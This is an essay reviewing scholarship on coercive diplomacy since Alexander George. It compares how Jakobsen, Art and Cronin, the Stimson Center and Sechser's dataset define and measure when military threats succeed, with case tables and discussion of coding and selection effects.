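# Coercive diplomacy after Alexander George: tests of when threats work, from Jakobsen to Sechser

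## What coercive diplomacy is and how its success is judged

Coercive diplomacy is the use of threats or limited force to make an adversary stop or undo something it has begun, without first defeating it. Inducements often accompany the threats. In the best-known case, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba, threatened force, and offered concessions in return. The Soviet Union removed the missiles without a war. The political scientist Alexander George set out the idea systematically in 1971. Since the end of the Cold War, researchers have studied how often and under what conditions such threats work, at first by comparing individual crises and later by compiling large datasets of threats. Their answers differ, partly because they define success differently.

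George built on a distinction that the economist Thomas Schelling drew in the 1960s between deterrence and compellence. Deterrence uses a threat to keep another state from starting something, while compellence uses one to make it change what it is doing or give up what it holds. A warning to Iraq in July 1990 not to invade Kuwait would have been deterrence, whereas the demand that autumn that it leave was compellence. As Bratton (2005) explains in *When Is Coercion Successful?*, Schelling saw that a deterring state can wait and punish only if the other side acts, but a compelling state often has to start punishing and continue until the other side complies.

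Another reason to expect compellence to be harder than deterrence is that a government that gives in to it changes course publicly and loses prestige and legitimacy at home and abroad. A deterred government only has to keep doing nothing, and it can say that it never intended to act. In practice, the two kinds of threat overlap. An order to "go no further", addressed to an army that has already crossed a border, is meant both to stop the current advance and to deter the next one.

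### George's concept and its conditions

*The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (1994), George and Simons's enlarged edition of the 1971 book, reserves the term coercive diplomacy for defensive aims, in which the challenger (the state making the demand) wants the target to stop or reverse an encroachment. George used the word blackmail for threats meant to make a victim hand over something of value. His term was therefore narrower than Schelling's compellence, which he also thought suggested too heavy a reliance on threats. He wanted to leave room for persuasion and compromise. The restriction to defensive aims is harder to apply than it looks, because the two sides in a crisis rarely agree on what the status quo was. George himself saw that defence and offence become hard to distinguish when the challenger demands a change in the target's government, the most ambitious demand on his scale.

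George allowed only "exemplary" uses of force, just large enough to show resolve and make the threat of more force believable. He counted even Kennedy's order in April 1961 that American "civilian advisers" in Laos put on their uniforms as such a use.

The strategy takes four forms. In the mildest, "try and see", the challenger makes a demand or takes one limited step, sets no deadline, and waits for the effect before doing more. In the "gradual turning of the screw", the challenger announces from the start that it will increase pressure, then does so step by step. A full ultimatum combines a specific demand, a time limit, and a threat strong and credible enough to make compliance the better choice. A tacit ultimatum conveys the same urgency without stating every element, for example through military deployments. The book applies these categories to seven American attempts at coercive diplomacy.

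| Case | What the United States wanted | Form | Verdict of George and Simons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1941 | Withdrawal from China | Tacit ultimatum (oil embargo) | Failure |
| Laos, 1961–62 | A halt to the communist advance | A version of the ultimatum | Success |
| Cuba, 1962 | Removal of Soviet missiles | A version of the ultimatum | Success |
| North Vietnam, 1965 | An end to its campaign in the South | Milder forms | Failure |
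| Nicaragua, 1980s | A change of government | Milder forms | Ambiguous |
| Libya, 1986 | An end to support for terrorism | Milder forms | Ambiguous |
| Iraq, 1990–91 | Withdrawal from Kuwait | Turning of the screw, then ultimatum | Failure |

George and Simons drew from these cases eight conditions that favour success. The challenger should have a clear objective, strong motivation, strong leadership, adequate support at home and abroad, and precise terms for ending the crisis. The target should believe that the challenger cares more about the outcome, that time is short, and that refusal will bring unacceptable escalation. George and Simons gave most weight to these three beliefs and to precise terms. All four were present in Laos and Cuba, and no other case clearly showed more than one.

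Much depends on relative motivation, which the challenger can influence. The balance of motivation shifts in the challenger's favor if it demands only what it vitally needs and leaves the target's vital interests alone, and shifts further if it offers an inducement. Kennedy did both in the Cuban missile crisis. In 1941, by contrast, the United States cut off the oil on which Japan's forces ran and demanded that Japan give up its conquests in China. Japanese leaders felt the urgency and feared the consequences, as the theory requires, but concluded that war was more acceptable than compliance.

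All this is plausible but very hard to test. Eight conditions, each either present or absent, can combine in 256 ways, but there are only seven cases, two of them clear successes. Both successes combined a credible threat with a substantial inducement, so nobody can tell from them which did more. Urgency, by definition, appears only where the challenger used some kind of ultimatum. George and Simons were careful to call no condition sufficient and almost none necessary.

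Evidence about motivation is a deeper problem, because it depends on what foreign leaders believed, and the documents are usually missing. Inferring from Hanoi's refusal in 1965 that Hanoi must have cared more is the type of after-the-fact explanation that George called circular. He wanted evidence of how both sides reached their decisions. He and Simons did not have that evidence for Iraq, and they admitted that no conclusive account of Saddam Hussein's refusal was possible.

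Evidence of resolve sometimes predates the outcome. Bratton points out that North Vietnam's leaders had argued for a decade over confronting the United States, and that some had staked their careers on not yielding. Khrushchev had decided to send missiles to Cuba only about six months before the crisis, with a small circle of advisers. Researchers can use such differences to help judge resolve without looking at who gave way. But gathering this evidence takes detailed historical research on each case, which is one reason Peter Viggo Jakobsen, in the next major attempt at a test, cut George's list to four conditions.

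### What counts as success

Coercive diplomacy succeeds only if the target chooses to comply. Schelling contrasted coercion with brute force, in which a state uses military action to take or impose what the other side refused to concede. In *Kosovo and the Great Air Power Debate*, Daniel Byman and Matthew Waxman (2000) judge coercion successful when the adversary gives in while it still has the power to resist.

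Scholars have applied that idea to the same war and reached opposite verdicts. Janice Gross Stein judged the Gulf War a failure of coercion from the moment the ground war began, because the aim had been to get Iraq to leave Kuwait without having to expel it. Robert Pape, who studies strategic bombing, lists it as a success because Iraq retreated before the coalition had to conquer Iraq itself. Scholars also disagree about Kosovo, which President Milosevic gave up after NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days in 1999. Coercion succeeded if the case begins with the first bomb. Bratton begins it in March 1998 and finds a year of threats that failed, so that NATO needed an air war to get what it wanted. Haun, in *Coercion, Survival, and War* (2015), concludes that coercive diplomacy failed but coercion eventually succeeded. That seems the best way to classify the case, because 78 days of bombing is far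 more than exemplary force in George's sense, yet Serbia could still have fought on.

Such judgements matter a great deal to the totals when samples are small. In her book *Cheap Threats* (2016), Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain found that American attempts at compellence succeeded in 55 per cent of eleven Cold War cases and 25 per cent of eight later ones. Todd Sechser, who built the dataset of military threats that later studies use, disputed three of the eleven. He argues in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy* that there is no evidence that a rumoured nuclear ultimatum of 1953 ever reached China. In 1970, when Syrian tanks entered Jordan, the United States sent ships to the Mediterranean to deter the Soviet Union, but breakdowns and Jordanian resistance stopped the tanks. North Vietnam signed a peace agreement after the Christmas bombing of 1972, but it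 had accepted nearly identical terms three months earlier. Counting these three cases as failures lowers the Cold War success rate to 27 per cent, almost the same as the rate for the later period.

Classifying outcomes only as success or failure also hides partial compliance. During the Gulf War, Iraq offered to withdraw from part of Kuwait but rejected the rest of the coalition's demands. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* (2001), a statistical study of crises between 1895 and 1985, adds compromise as a midpoint between success and failure. Compromise was the only outcome strongly linked to the balance of power. These crises involved deterrence, so the finding may not apply to compellence, but it suggests that using only two categories can hide an effect.

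Judgements of success also depend on how long compliance has to last. According to RAND's *Coercing Saddam Hussein* (1998), Iraq stopped obstructing United Nations weapons inspections in 1993 and backed down from a second invasion of Kuwait in 1994, but kept provoking crises. China's missile tests near Taiwan in 1995–96 led Taiwan's president to scale back his campaign for international recognition. He resumed it after winning re-election, and defence cooperation between Taiwan and the United States, which had been declining, revived. Bratton would set a high standard, refusing to put the 1972 bombing in the same class as Japan's surrender in 1945 because South Vietnam fell in 1975 anyway.

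The objection is reasonable as a judgement on policy, but it is too strict a standard for scoring threats, because a target's conduct years later depends on many things besides the original threat. It seems better to record whether the target did what the challenger demanded and, separately, how long that lasted.

### Coercion as a two-sided contest

Byman and Waxman have a more basic objection to counting successes. They begin with a formula that Pape and many others use in some version. Let B be the benefits a target would lose by conceding and p(B) its chance of keeping them if it resists; let C be the costs of resisting and p(C) the chance of suffering them. The target concedes when

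p(B) × B < p(C) × C.

Byman and Waxman accept this as an abstraction, but object that it encourages analysts to picture a challenger adjusting the costs while the target only recalculates. Real targets also act to change the terms of the formula. A government can shift resources from civilian to military use to blunt the attack on its defences, and it can repress the unrest that the challenger hopes to stir up. It can also coerce the challenger in return, by escalating or by splitting the opposing coalition, and if that works the threat may end.

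This counter-coercion is central to Byman and Waxman's explanation, in *The Dynamics of Coercion* (2002), of why regional powers keep defying a much stronger United States. Part of their explanation is that coalitions and domestic politics limit American action. As Sechser summarises it, their 1999 article had already argued that American efforts to keep the costs of war down show adversaries how to outlast the United States. In Kosovo, Serbia tried counter-coercion but could neither break up NATO nor win Russia's backing. Byman and Waxman rank this failure among the main reasons Milosevic surrendered, along with his fear of unrest at home and the threat of a ground invasion.

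Strong states exert some pressure all the time, so a "case" of coercion, seen this way, is a rise above an existing level of threat. Pressures also work in combination. In Korea, for example, heavy conventional bombing may have made the American atomic threat more believable. The right question about the Christmas bombing of 1972 is therefore, in their view, how far the additional force raised the probability that Hanoi would do something it would not otherwise have done, rather than whether the bombing coerced North Vietnam. Force or threats can also lower that probability. Before the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, threats contributed to an escalation that nobody intended, and coding cases only as success or failure records such a backfire as if the threat had no effect.

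A hypothetical example shows the appeal of judging a threat by how much it raises the probability of compliance. Suppose one target is 80 per cent likely to comply without a threat and 85 per cent likely with one, and it complies. A second target is 5 per cent likely to comply without a threat and 40 per cent likely with one, and it refuses. The usual coding records the first threat as a success and the second as a failure, although the second raised the probability of compliance by 35 percentage points, seven times as much as the first.

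This test is hard to apply to a single crisis because it requires two probabilities, one of them for a world in which the challenger made no threat. Byman and Waxman say that only a close study of decision-making in Belgrade could settle the Kosovo case, and they describe Milosevic's motives as opaque. When an interviewer asked why the Serbs withdrew, NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, said to ask Milosevic, "and he'll never tell you." Byman and Waxman concede that researchers must mostly rely on observed behaviour.

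With many crises, researchers could in principle estimate how much a threat raised the chance of compliance by comparing threatened targets with similar unthreatened ones. But a dataset of threats contains no unthreatened targets, and challengers do not choose whom to threaten at random. A target's earlier offers sometimes give a rough idea of how likely it was to comply before the threat. North Vietnam accepted nearly the same terms three months before the Christmas bombing, which suggests that it was already likely to agree and that the bombing added little. It is therefore useful to ask of each supposed success how much the threat changed the likelihood of compliance, but researchers should not expect the answer to be a score.

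### Threats that were never needed

Because challengers choose whom to threaten, the recorded cases are not a random sample of all potential cases, a problem social scientists call a selection effect. A powerful state might have a hundred disputes, for example. In sixty of them the other side is weak-willed, expects a threat, and gives way before one is made. The state threatens the remaining forty, and ten comply. A researcher who counts only threats will report a success rate of 25 per cent, although the state got its way in seventy of the hundred disputes.

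The recorded success rate can also overstate a state's influence. Suppose the same state recognises twenty of the forty as hopeless and leaves them alone. It now makes twenty threats, ten of them work, and the recorded rate doubles to 50 per cent with no change in the state's influence. Haun remarks that in theory coercion should always succeed, since a state should choose it only when it expects the target to acquiesce. In practice challengers sometimes misjudge their targets because, as Sechser puts it in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* (2018), they are like poker players who see only their own cards. Where threats are risky, states that are not serious tend not to make them, so those that do are more determined.

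A raw success rate is a poor measure of how much influence a state has. The Stimson Center's *Military Coercion and US Foreign Policy* (2020) reports that American attempts between 1991 and 2018 succeeded half the time, twice the success rate Chamberlain found for the years after the Cold War. Different rules for selecting and judging cases could alone produce a gap that large. In *Air Power as a Coercive Instrument* (1999), Byman, Waxman and Larson did not consider their own cases a representative sample, and offered their conclusions as hypotheses.

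There is little evidence that targets concede in anticipation of threats, so a low success rate should not be assumed to hide many unrecorded successes. Leaving out such early concessions is most misleading when states are compared. If strong states win more of them than weak states do, their later threats will face more stubborn targets, and success rates will make military power look less useful than it is.

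## Jakobsen's four conditions and the record of Western cases

George's conditions depended largely on what the target believed. Jakobsen's four concern what the challenger does, which researchers can usually observe. He called them the "ideal policy" and tested them in *Western Use of Coercive Diplomacy after the Cold War* (1998) on the Gulf conflict of 1990–91, the Yugoslav wars of 1991–95 and the effort to restore Haiti's president in 1991–94. Under the ideal policy, the challenger

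1. makes a credible threat to defeat the target, or deny it its objectives, quickly and at little cost;
2. sets a deadline for compliance;
3. gives credible assurances that it will not follow compliance with new demands;
4. offers inducements.

Jakobsen explains in *Coercive Diplomacy* (2007) that he designed the policy for highly committed adversaries: military aggressors, states seeking weapons of mass destruction, and terrorists and their sponsors. Such adversaries act even though they know others might use force against them, so a threat of some pain is unlikely to move them. They have to expect to lose what they are fighting for. A deadline shows resolve and leaves less room for stalling, while assurances and inducements build trust and make compliance less costly. It is difficult to frighten and reassure the same government at once, because threats can harden its resistance and concessions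 can make the challenger look weak.

Jakobsen claims that the policy is necessary but not sufficient. Without it, coercive diplomacy against a highly committed adversary is "guaranteed to fail". Even with it, the attempt may fail, because the target may misjudge the situation or may prefer military defeat to a surrender that would remove its leaders from power. Only a success without the full policy therefore counts against the claim.

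### The test against 37 exchanges

Jakobsen's 2007 survey covers 37 exchanges between 1990 and 2005 in which Western states used explicit threats, sanctions or limited force. An exchange is one round of a crisis, so Bosnia alone accounts for seven. Twenty-one exchanges concerned aggression, nine weapons programmes and nine terrorism, with two Libyan exchanges counted under both weapons programmes and terrorism. Jakobsen calls compliance without any use of force a cheap success, compliance after limited force a costly success, and escalation to full-scale force a failure.

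He finds five lasting successes, two cheap (Haiti in 1994 and Libya in 2003) and three costly (Bosnia in 1995, Iraqi Kurdistan in 1996 and Kosovo in 1999). He also lists ten temporary successes, in which the target complied but later defied the challenger again, and 18 failures. Of the remaining four cases, two were still under way when he wrote, and two were American missile strikes, on Iraq in 1993 and Sudan in 1998, whose effect he could not determine.

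| Strategy | Lasting success | Temporary success | Failure | Unclear or ongoing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ideal policy | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Anything less | 2 | 6 | 18 | 4 | 30 |

The seven exchanges with the full policy are Somalia in 1992–93, Bosnia in February 1994 and again in August–September 1995, Haiti in 1994, Kosovo in autumn 1998 and spring 1999, and Pakistan in 2001. The association between the full policy and lasting success is strong. If the policy made no difference, the chance of at least three of the five lasting successes falling among these seven would be about 4 per cent. That figure is only a rough guide because it treats the exchanges as independent, and rounds of the same crisis are not.

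It is harder to show that the policy is necessary. Jakobsen supports the policy by pointing out that every exchange over aggression that used it in full ended in temporary or lasting success. But if temporary successes count as evidence for the policy, the six that occurred without it count as evidence against its necessity. In total, eight of the 15 temporary or lasting successes came without the full policy. It is clearly not necessary for short-lived compliance. In June 1992, for example, a threat that Jakobsen describes as weak was followed by a temporary end to the shelling of Sarajevo airport.

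If only lasting success counts, there are two exceptions. In August 1996 Iraqi troops entered the Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq and seized Irbil, its main city. The United States fired 44 cruise missiles and enlarged a no-fly zone, and the troops left. Jakobsen scores this as a costly success, achieved without a deadline, assurances or inducements. Jon Alterman disagrees in his chapter of Art and Cronin's *The United States and Coercive Diplomacy* (2003). The missiles hit targets 400 miles south of the fighting, and by then Iraq had arguably achieved its aims by rounding up opponents and destroying a significant CIA operation. Alterman's reading seems better, and it means this case is not an exception.

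Libya is harder to explain away. For the round that ended in 2003, Jakobsen lists sanctions, implicit threats, inducements and assurances, but no explicit threat of force and no deadline. Arguing that Libya fell outside the theory because it was no longer highly committed would be the circular reasoning George warned against, unless the evidence of weak commitment predates Libya's decision to comply. A single clear exception refutes "guaranteed to fail", and elsewhere in the article Jakobsen says more cautiously that the cases "generally" bear out his expectation. Such an exception does not refute the weaker claim that the full policy makes lasting compliance more likely.

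Changing the definition could hide this problem. Jakobsen's textbook chapter *Coercive Diplomacy* (2018) defines the strategy as threats or limited force combined with inducements and assurances. This excludes bare threats, so every case meets two of the four conditions by definition. His 2007 definition requires only threats or limited force, which makes it better for a test.

### Judging credibility before the outcome

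A threat is credible if the target believes it, and the most visible sign of that belief is that the target gave way. A researcher who knows the outcome will therefore be tempted to call the threats that worked credible and the rest weak.

Jakobsen describes as credible NATO's threats against Serbia in February–March 1999 and the American threats against the Taliban in September 2001 and Iraq in 2002–03. All of them failed, so he did not simply infer credibility from success. But he states no rule for the label that another researcher could apply. For the months before the 1991 Gulf War, he lists "threats of force" without calling them credible. Alterman calls the same threat direct, credible and potent, and suggests that the missing element may have been an inducement that would have let Saddam Hussein keep power. A stricter test would rely on signs that exist before the target answers,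 such as troops in position, legal authority to use them and an announced date.

The requirement that the threatened victory be quick and involve few losses is just as open to interpretation. Jakobsen counts Kosovo in 1999 as a case of the full policy and a costly success. If the long bombing campaign is instead counted as a war, the full policy failed once in seven attempts. That failure would not refute the claim that the policy is necessary for success. But if Alterman's verdict on Kurdistan is also accepted, the survey has only three lasting successes, two with the full policy and one without, which are too few to support much of a theory.

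### Haiti and Kosovo, round by round

Successive rounds of one crisis are a better comparison because the target stays the same. In Haiti, Western states also made the same demand throughout, that the officers who had overthrown President Jean-Bertrand Aristide in 1991 step down and let him return. In 1991–92 they relied on sanctions, which Jakobsen calls ineffective. In 1993 and early 1994 they tightened the sanctions and set a deadline, but this failed too. Between May and September 1994 they combined a credible threat of invasion with a deadline, inducements and assurances, and the officers gave way without a fight.

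Jakobsen thinks that getting leaders to give up power is among the hardest goals to achieve through threats. Leaders who fear for their position or their lives have little reason to comply unless they face certain defeat and can expect a comfortable exile. The United States could arrange both in Haiti, but he doubts that it will often be able to do so elsewhere.

In the last hours of the crisis, former President Jimmy Carter, Colin Powell and Senator Sam Nunn were negotiating in person with General Raoul Cédras, the coup's leader. Robert Pastor, who was present, wrote the Haiti chapter for Art and Cronin. Richard Norton (2004), in his review *The United States and Coercive Diplomacy*, thinks that Pastor overstates the importance of the talks, since Cédras yielded only after he had confirmation that the invasion force was on its way. It is therefore debatable whether Haiti was a last-minute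 success of coercive diplomacy or a very short war without casualties. It is also hard to see why Cédras waited so long if the threat was already credible in the summer.

The Haiti case doesn't show which condition mattered, because the military threat, the inducements and the assurances all arrived in the third round. Only the deadline had been tried earlier, backed by sanctions alone, and it failed. Kosovo is more useful. In June 1998 NATO combined a deadline, inducements and assurances with a weak threat, and failed. That autumn it made the threat credible, kept the other three conditions and won temporary compliance. In early 1999 it kept the credible threat and the deadline but dropped the inducements and assurances, and Serbia refused. Serbia withdrew only after NATO had restored the inducements and assurances and bombed.

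This is the pattern Jakobsen would expect, but NATO's demands also changed. In October 1998 NATO required Serbia to withdraw some of its forces and accept observers. By February 1999 it wanted access to all of Serbia, a Serbian withdrawal from Kosovo and a referendum on independence. The heavier demands could explain Serbia's refusal just as well as the missing assurances.

### Why the full policy is rare

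Jakobsen blames most failures on the Western governments making the threats. In conflicts over aggression that did not touch their own security, they were usually unwilling to threaten serious force. Against terrorism, especially after September 2001, they were willing to do so but offered too little in return for compliance. The United States tried missile strikes against Al Qaida and the Taliban in 1998, an ultimatum in September 2001 and limited bombing that October, and all three attempts failed. Jakobsen considers its offer to leave the Taliban in power unconvincing. Pakistan, which received assurances and inducements along with a threat and a deadline, agreed to stop supporting the Taliban, though only for a time. When the United States later relied on diplomatic pressure and inducements alone, Pakistan did not comply.

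The full policy's success in this record may also be partly due to the circumstances in which it was used. A government that prepares an invasion, sets a deadline and offers generous terms probably cares a great deal about the outcome and expects to win. Jakobsen observes that Western states use coercive diplomacy effectively against aggression only where the prospects of military success are high and the risk of casualties is low. If so, governments adopt the full policy mostly in the easier cases.

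The overall success rate also depends on whether one counts exchanges or whole confrontations. Five of the 37 exchanges, or 14 per cent, ended in lasting success. But only the last exchange in a confrontation can end that way, so every earlier one lowers the rate. The 37 exchanges make up roughly 16 confrontations, of which five, or 31 per cent, ended in lasting success.

### Art and Cronin's American cases

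Robert Art and Patrick Cronin asked specialists to judge American attempts at coercive diplomacy in Somalia, Bosnia and Kosovo, Haiti, North Korea, the Taiwan Strait and Iraq, and against terrorism. Art then compared the results. Their book covers only cases with a threat or use of force, so it excludes sanctions alone, which Jakobsen accepts. It also includes the Taiwan crisis of 1995–96, which Jakobsen leaves out because the threats were implicit. Norton regrets that the contributors did not follow a common format, which makes their verdicts harder to compare. One contributor, William Drennan, argues that North Korea successfully coerced the United States in the Korean nuclear crisis.

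Accounts of the totals in *The United States and Coercive Diplomacy* differ. USIP's announcement of the book refers to eight uses since the Cold War, which seems to be a count of crises. Schore, in *Hollow Threats* (2015), cites Art's concluding chapter for four successes in 16 cases, or 25 per cent. Burgess, in *Playing Poker with a Committee* (2007), cites the next page of the same chapter for an aggregate success rate of 32 per cent, and Norton reports Art's conclusion as two failures in every three attempts. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), count 15 prominent cases, with no complete success and more failures than qualified successes.

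Much of the disagreement probably comes from how partial successes are classified. With 16 cases, reclassifying one changes the success rate by six percentage points. It seems safe to say that the United States made about 16 attempts in eight crises and achieved at least a qualified success in a quarter to a third of them.

Art and Cronin trace the low rate to two obstacles: a target's resolve is hard for outsiders to estimate, and giving in damages the target's standing. Art's advice to policymakers repeats four of George's guidelines and adds two of his own. One is to prefer "demonstrative denial" to limited punishment. Such denial uses a little force to show the target that it cannot achieve its aim, whereas punishment hurts something it values. Jakobsen's tables offer some support for this advice. The United States relied on cruise missile strikes in four of the rounds he lists (Iraq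 in 1993 and 1996, Sudan in 1998, and Afghanistan from 1998), and if Alterman is right about 1996, none of them clearly produced compliance. But Norton suspects that the 1993 strike, a response to a plot to kill former President George Bush, was simply a reprisal.

Art's other rule is never to try coercive diplomacy without being willing to go to war if it fails. This is sound advice for a government tempted to bluff. Norton adds that a government already set on war has little to lose from an attempt that is unlikely to work, and that such an attempt should not count as a policy failure. Art concedes that leaders sometimes threaten mainly to persuade their own public that they have tried everything. According to Alterman, the "nightmare scenario" in Washington before the 1991 Gulf War appears to have been partial Iraqi compliance, which would have weakened the coalition's resolve to fight.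 When the challenger partly hopes for a refusal, the outcome is weak evidence of what a sincere offer could have achieved.

### Later tests

Coalitions, which might be expected to coerce poorly, made most of the Western attempts. Burgess compares them to a poker player who needs a committee's consent before every bet. He examined three episodes of the Bosnian war and the 1990 crisis over Kuwait. Coalition members disagreed about risks, force and ultimatums, as critics had predicted, but mounting pressure for action and a powerful member's leadership eventually produced strategies close to the ideal policy. This evidence suggests that coalitions delay the policy more than they prevent it. Burgess's verdict on Kuwait is open to question, though, because Jakobsen lists neither inducements nor assurances for that crisis.

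Høigaard (2017), in *Give Coercive Diplomacy a Chance?*, compared Libya in 2003 with Libya in 2011, when the United States and its allies tried to stop Muammar Gaddafi's forces from attacking civilians in Benghazi. He attributes the 2011 failure to a lack of tangible assurances and inducements. Gaddafi also underestimated the threat, because the challengers had made it conditional on international support. The case fits the theory but is a weak test of it, because most attempts without the full ideal policy fail. Høigaard also broadened one of the four conditions and treats the 2003 success as a confirmation of the ideal policy, while Jakobsen's own survey shows it as an exception. The theory needs tighter definitions if its main counterexample can be counted as a confirmation.

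Other work also finds the challenger often at fault. Schore, who studied Somalia, Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2011–14, judges all three failures. He finds that American threats were less menacing, credible and consistent than Washington believed, and recommends making fewer of them. *US coercive diplomacy and the global order* (2025), which covers 1991 to 2020, blames poor planning, management and coordination. However, Jakobsen writes in an endorsement of Tim Sweijs's book on ultimatums that they prove "far more successful than is commonly believed". Governments may reserve ultimatums for crises in which they are ready to fight, so the deadline itself may not be the cause of the success.

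The largest of these studies is the Stimson Center's 2020 book, by Melanie Sisson, James Siebens and Barry Blechman. Sisson and Blechman described its methods at the Brookings Institution's *How the United States Can Use Force Short of War* (2020). They looked at more than 100 incidents between January 1991 and June 2018, including attempts to deter an adversary once a challenge had arisen, but left out the War on Terror. Success ranged from 92 per cent when the aim was to preserve an ally's territory to 17 per cent when it was to change a regime. The overall rate was 50 per cent, much higher than Jakobsen's, probably partly because protecting territory often involves deterrence. The low figure for regime change fits his account of why leaders resist such demands.

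In the statistical analysis, targets were more likely to comply when the United States moved forces of any kind into the region from outside and when it made specific demands. Sanctions and vague public threats made compliance less likely. Bombing, high-level talks and the number of American troops already in the region had no detectable effect. Sisson called these effects causal, which is a strong claim for historical data. Governments tend to impose sanctions on targets that are already stubborn, and she acknowledged that a crisis that has reached bombing probably involves two very determined sides. The result on troops is easier to explain because, as Blechman pointed out, an adversary already knows about nearby forces when it decides to act, while new arrivals show that the United States is prepared to commit more.

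## Whether military power and democracy make threats more effective

In nearly all the crises that Jakobsen and Art studied, a strong state threatened a weaker one, so their cases include too few threats by weak states to show whether strength helps. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) covers 210 threats by states of every kind. In these data, stronger challengers succeeded less often than weaker ones, and democracies did no better than other states.

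### What the dataset counts

Sechser includes an episode if one state explicitly demanded that another change the status quo in some material way and threatened military force if it refused. Each episode has one target, so the Soviet threat to Britain and France over Suez in 1956 counts as two. Each new threat counts as a separate episode, but several demands backed by a single threat count as one. The disputes over German reparations after the First World War therefore appear several times, while a long list of Japanese demands on China in 1936 appears once.

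Sechser requires a material change because states disagree about what the status quo was. In 1950 the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai warned the United States not to cross the 38th parallel into North Korea. Some scholars call this compellence because Washington had already approved the crossing, but American troops had not yet crossed, so Sechser leaves it out. He also leaves out cases in which the challenger has already seized what it wants and tells the target to renounce its claim, since the target can comply by doing nothing. These rules classify some cases oddly, but other researchers can apply them without knowing how a crisis ended, which is hard to do with Jakobsen's label "credible".

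The dataset tests George's theory only in part. It includes aggressors' demands, such as Germany's on Czechoslovakia and Japan's on China in the 1930s, which George would have called blackmail. Japan is the most frequent challenger, with 28 episodes, compared with 21 for the United States. Sechser omits threats to rebels and terrorists, threats between states already at war, and demands that the challenger only implied. These omissions exclude a good part of Jakobsen's record, apparently including NATO's threats to the Bosnian Serbs. The dataset also has no variables for deadlines, assurances or inducements, so it cannot test three of Jakobsen's four conditions.

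Sechser's data improve most clearly on older datasets in how they code outcomes. The older datasets record which side came out ahead, which can credit a threat with what a war achieved. Sechser gives separate scores for how far the target complied voluntarily and how far the challenger got what it wanted by force, which he calls compulsion. By the older standard, the 1990–91 Kuwait crisis was an American victory. But Saddam Hussein rejected the demand to withdraw, and the coalition then expelled his army in six weeks of fighting, so Sechser's data record a failed threat followed by successful compulsion.

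In an earlier collection of compellent threats, published in 1986, Petersen made the opposite mistake of treating every war as a failed threat, even the surprise attack on Israel in 1973, which no demand had preceded. Sechser is also strict about timing. He does not count Iran's release of its American hostages in 1981 as compliance with the United States' demand, because the threat of force had faded by then.

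### Stronger challengers, lower success rates

Targets complied in full with 87 of the 210 threats, or 41.4 per cent. A target that gave way after some fighting can still count as having complied. Stricter definitions, which also require that the challenger use no force or kill fewer than 100 people, give lower rates because they can only remove successes from the 87, while the total stays at 210.

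Sechser cites two studies of threats to protect other states, which found success rates of 59 and 50 per cent. Both rates are higher than the rate for compellent threats, which is consistent with Schelling's view that deterrence is easier than compellence. Sechser calls this conclusion tentative, because states make the two kinds of threat in different circumstances.

| Challenger or threat | Episodes | Full compliance | Success rate |
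|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger outspends target militarily | 163 | 59 | 36.2% |
| Challenger does not | 47 | 28 | 59.6% |
| Challenger has nuclear weapons, target has none | 33 | 6 | 18.2% |
| No such advantage | 177 | 81 | 45.8% |
| Challenger makes a show of force | 162 | 81 | 50.0% |
| No show of force | 48 | 6 | 12.5% |
| Democratic challenger | 65 | 26 | 40.0% |
| Other challenger | 145 | 61 | 42.1% |

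The first three gaps in the table are larger than chance alone would usually produce. But each is a correlation between two variables, with nothing else held constant, and Sechser presents them as a starting point for fuller analysis.

Military spending does not measure how much each side wants the thing in dispute. A weak state that threatens a strong one may want it much more, and has probably chosen its moment carefully, which creates a selection effect. In 1922 and 1923 Turkey demanded that British, French and Italian forces leave territory it claimed from Greece. The three powers had far greater resources, but the land mattered less to them. George would have looked first at that difference in motivation.

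The nuclear result is harder still to interpret. No state could have a nuclear advantage before 1945, so the comparison group includes all the threats of the 1920s and 1930s, when Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union pressed weaker neighbours. Nuclear states also tend to outspend non-nuclear ones, so the spending and nuclear results partly overlap. If all 33 episodes with a nuclear advantage also involved higher spending, the other 130 high-spending challengers succeeded about 41 per cent of the time, and leaving out the nuclear episodes narrows the gap between high and low spenders from 23 percentage points to 19.

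Most of these 33 episodes may not have involved a nuclear threat. The six successes were Soviet threats to France in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and American threats to the Dominican Republic in 1961 and to Haiti, Yugoslavia and Iraq in the 1990s. Sechser thinks that, of these six, only the 1956 threat plausibly invoked nuclear weapons. The Cuban Missile Crisis is in the comparison group rather than among the 33, because both sides had nuclear weapons and the measure ignores the size of their arsenals.

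Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal, by contrast, found in 2009 that states with nuclear superiority tend to win crises. Winning a crisis is not the same as getting a target to comply with a threat, which may explain part of the disagreement. In later work with Matthew Fuhrmann, Sechser has continued to argue that nuclear weapons are poor instruments of blackmail. The figures support a modest version of that claim, that owning nuclear weapons has not given states an evident advantage in extracting concessions from states without them. There have been too few explicit nuclear threats to show much about how a target would respond to one.

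The most encouraging result for a would-be coercer is that threats worked four times as often when the challenger mobilised troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres. This fits the Stimson Center's finding that targets were more likely to comply when the United States moved forces in from outside the region. Bluffers are less likely to mobilise because it is expensive, so the target can infer that the threat is probably serious. But the effect of mobilising is hard to isolate, because challengers that mobilise probably care more and are readier to fight, and some of their threats might have worked without the troops.

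### Why a target might defy a stronger state

Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, offers an explanation of why a challenger's power might make its threats less effective. A target has to think about the next demand as well as the present one. If it gives in, the challenger may conclude that it is weak and demand more, so the target may fight now to protect what it has left.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a target would lose 100 by conceding and 105 by fighting. It concedes. If it expects a concession to bring further demands, and puts the later losses at 20, its total loss from conceding rises to 120, so it fights. The challenger can still avoid war by reducing its demand to one that the target would lose 85 by meeting, or by keeping the original demand and offering a payment worth 15. Either step makes the total loss from conceding 105, the same as from fighting, and *A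 Bargaining Theory of Coercion* assumes that states choose peace when the two are equal.

Sechser argues that military strength contributes to information problems, which make strong challengers more likely to underestimate how much conceding would damage the target's reputation. If the damage is 20 but the challenger guesses 5, it believes the target would lose 105 by meeting the full demand, and sees no need to soften it. The target knows it would lose 120, and refuses.

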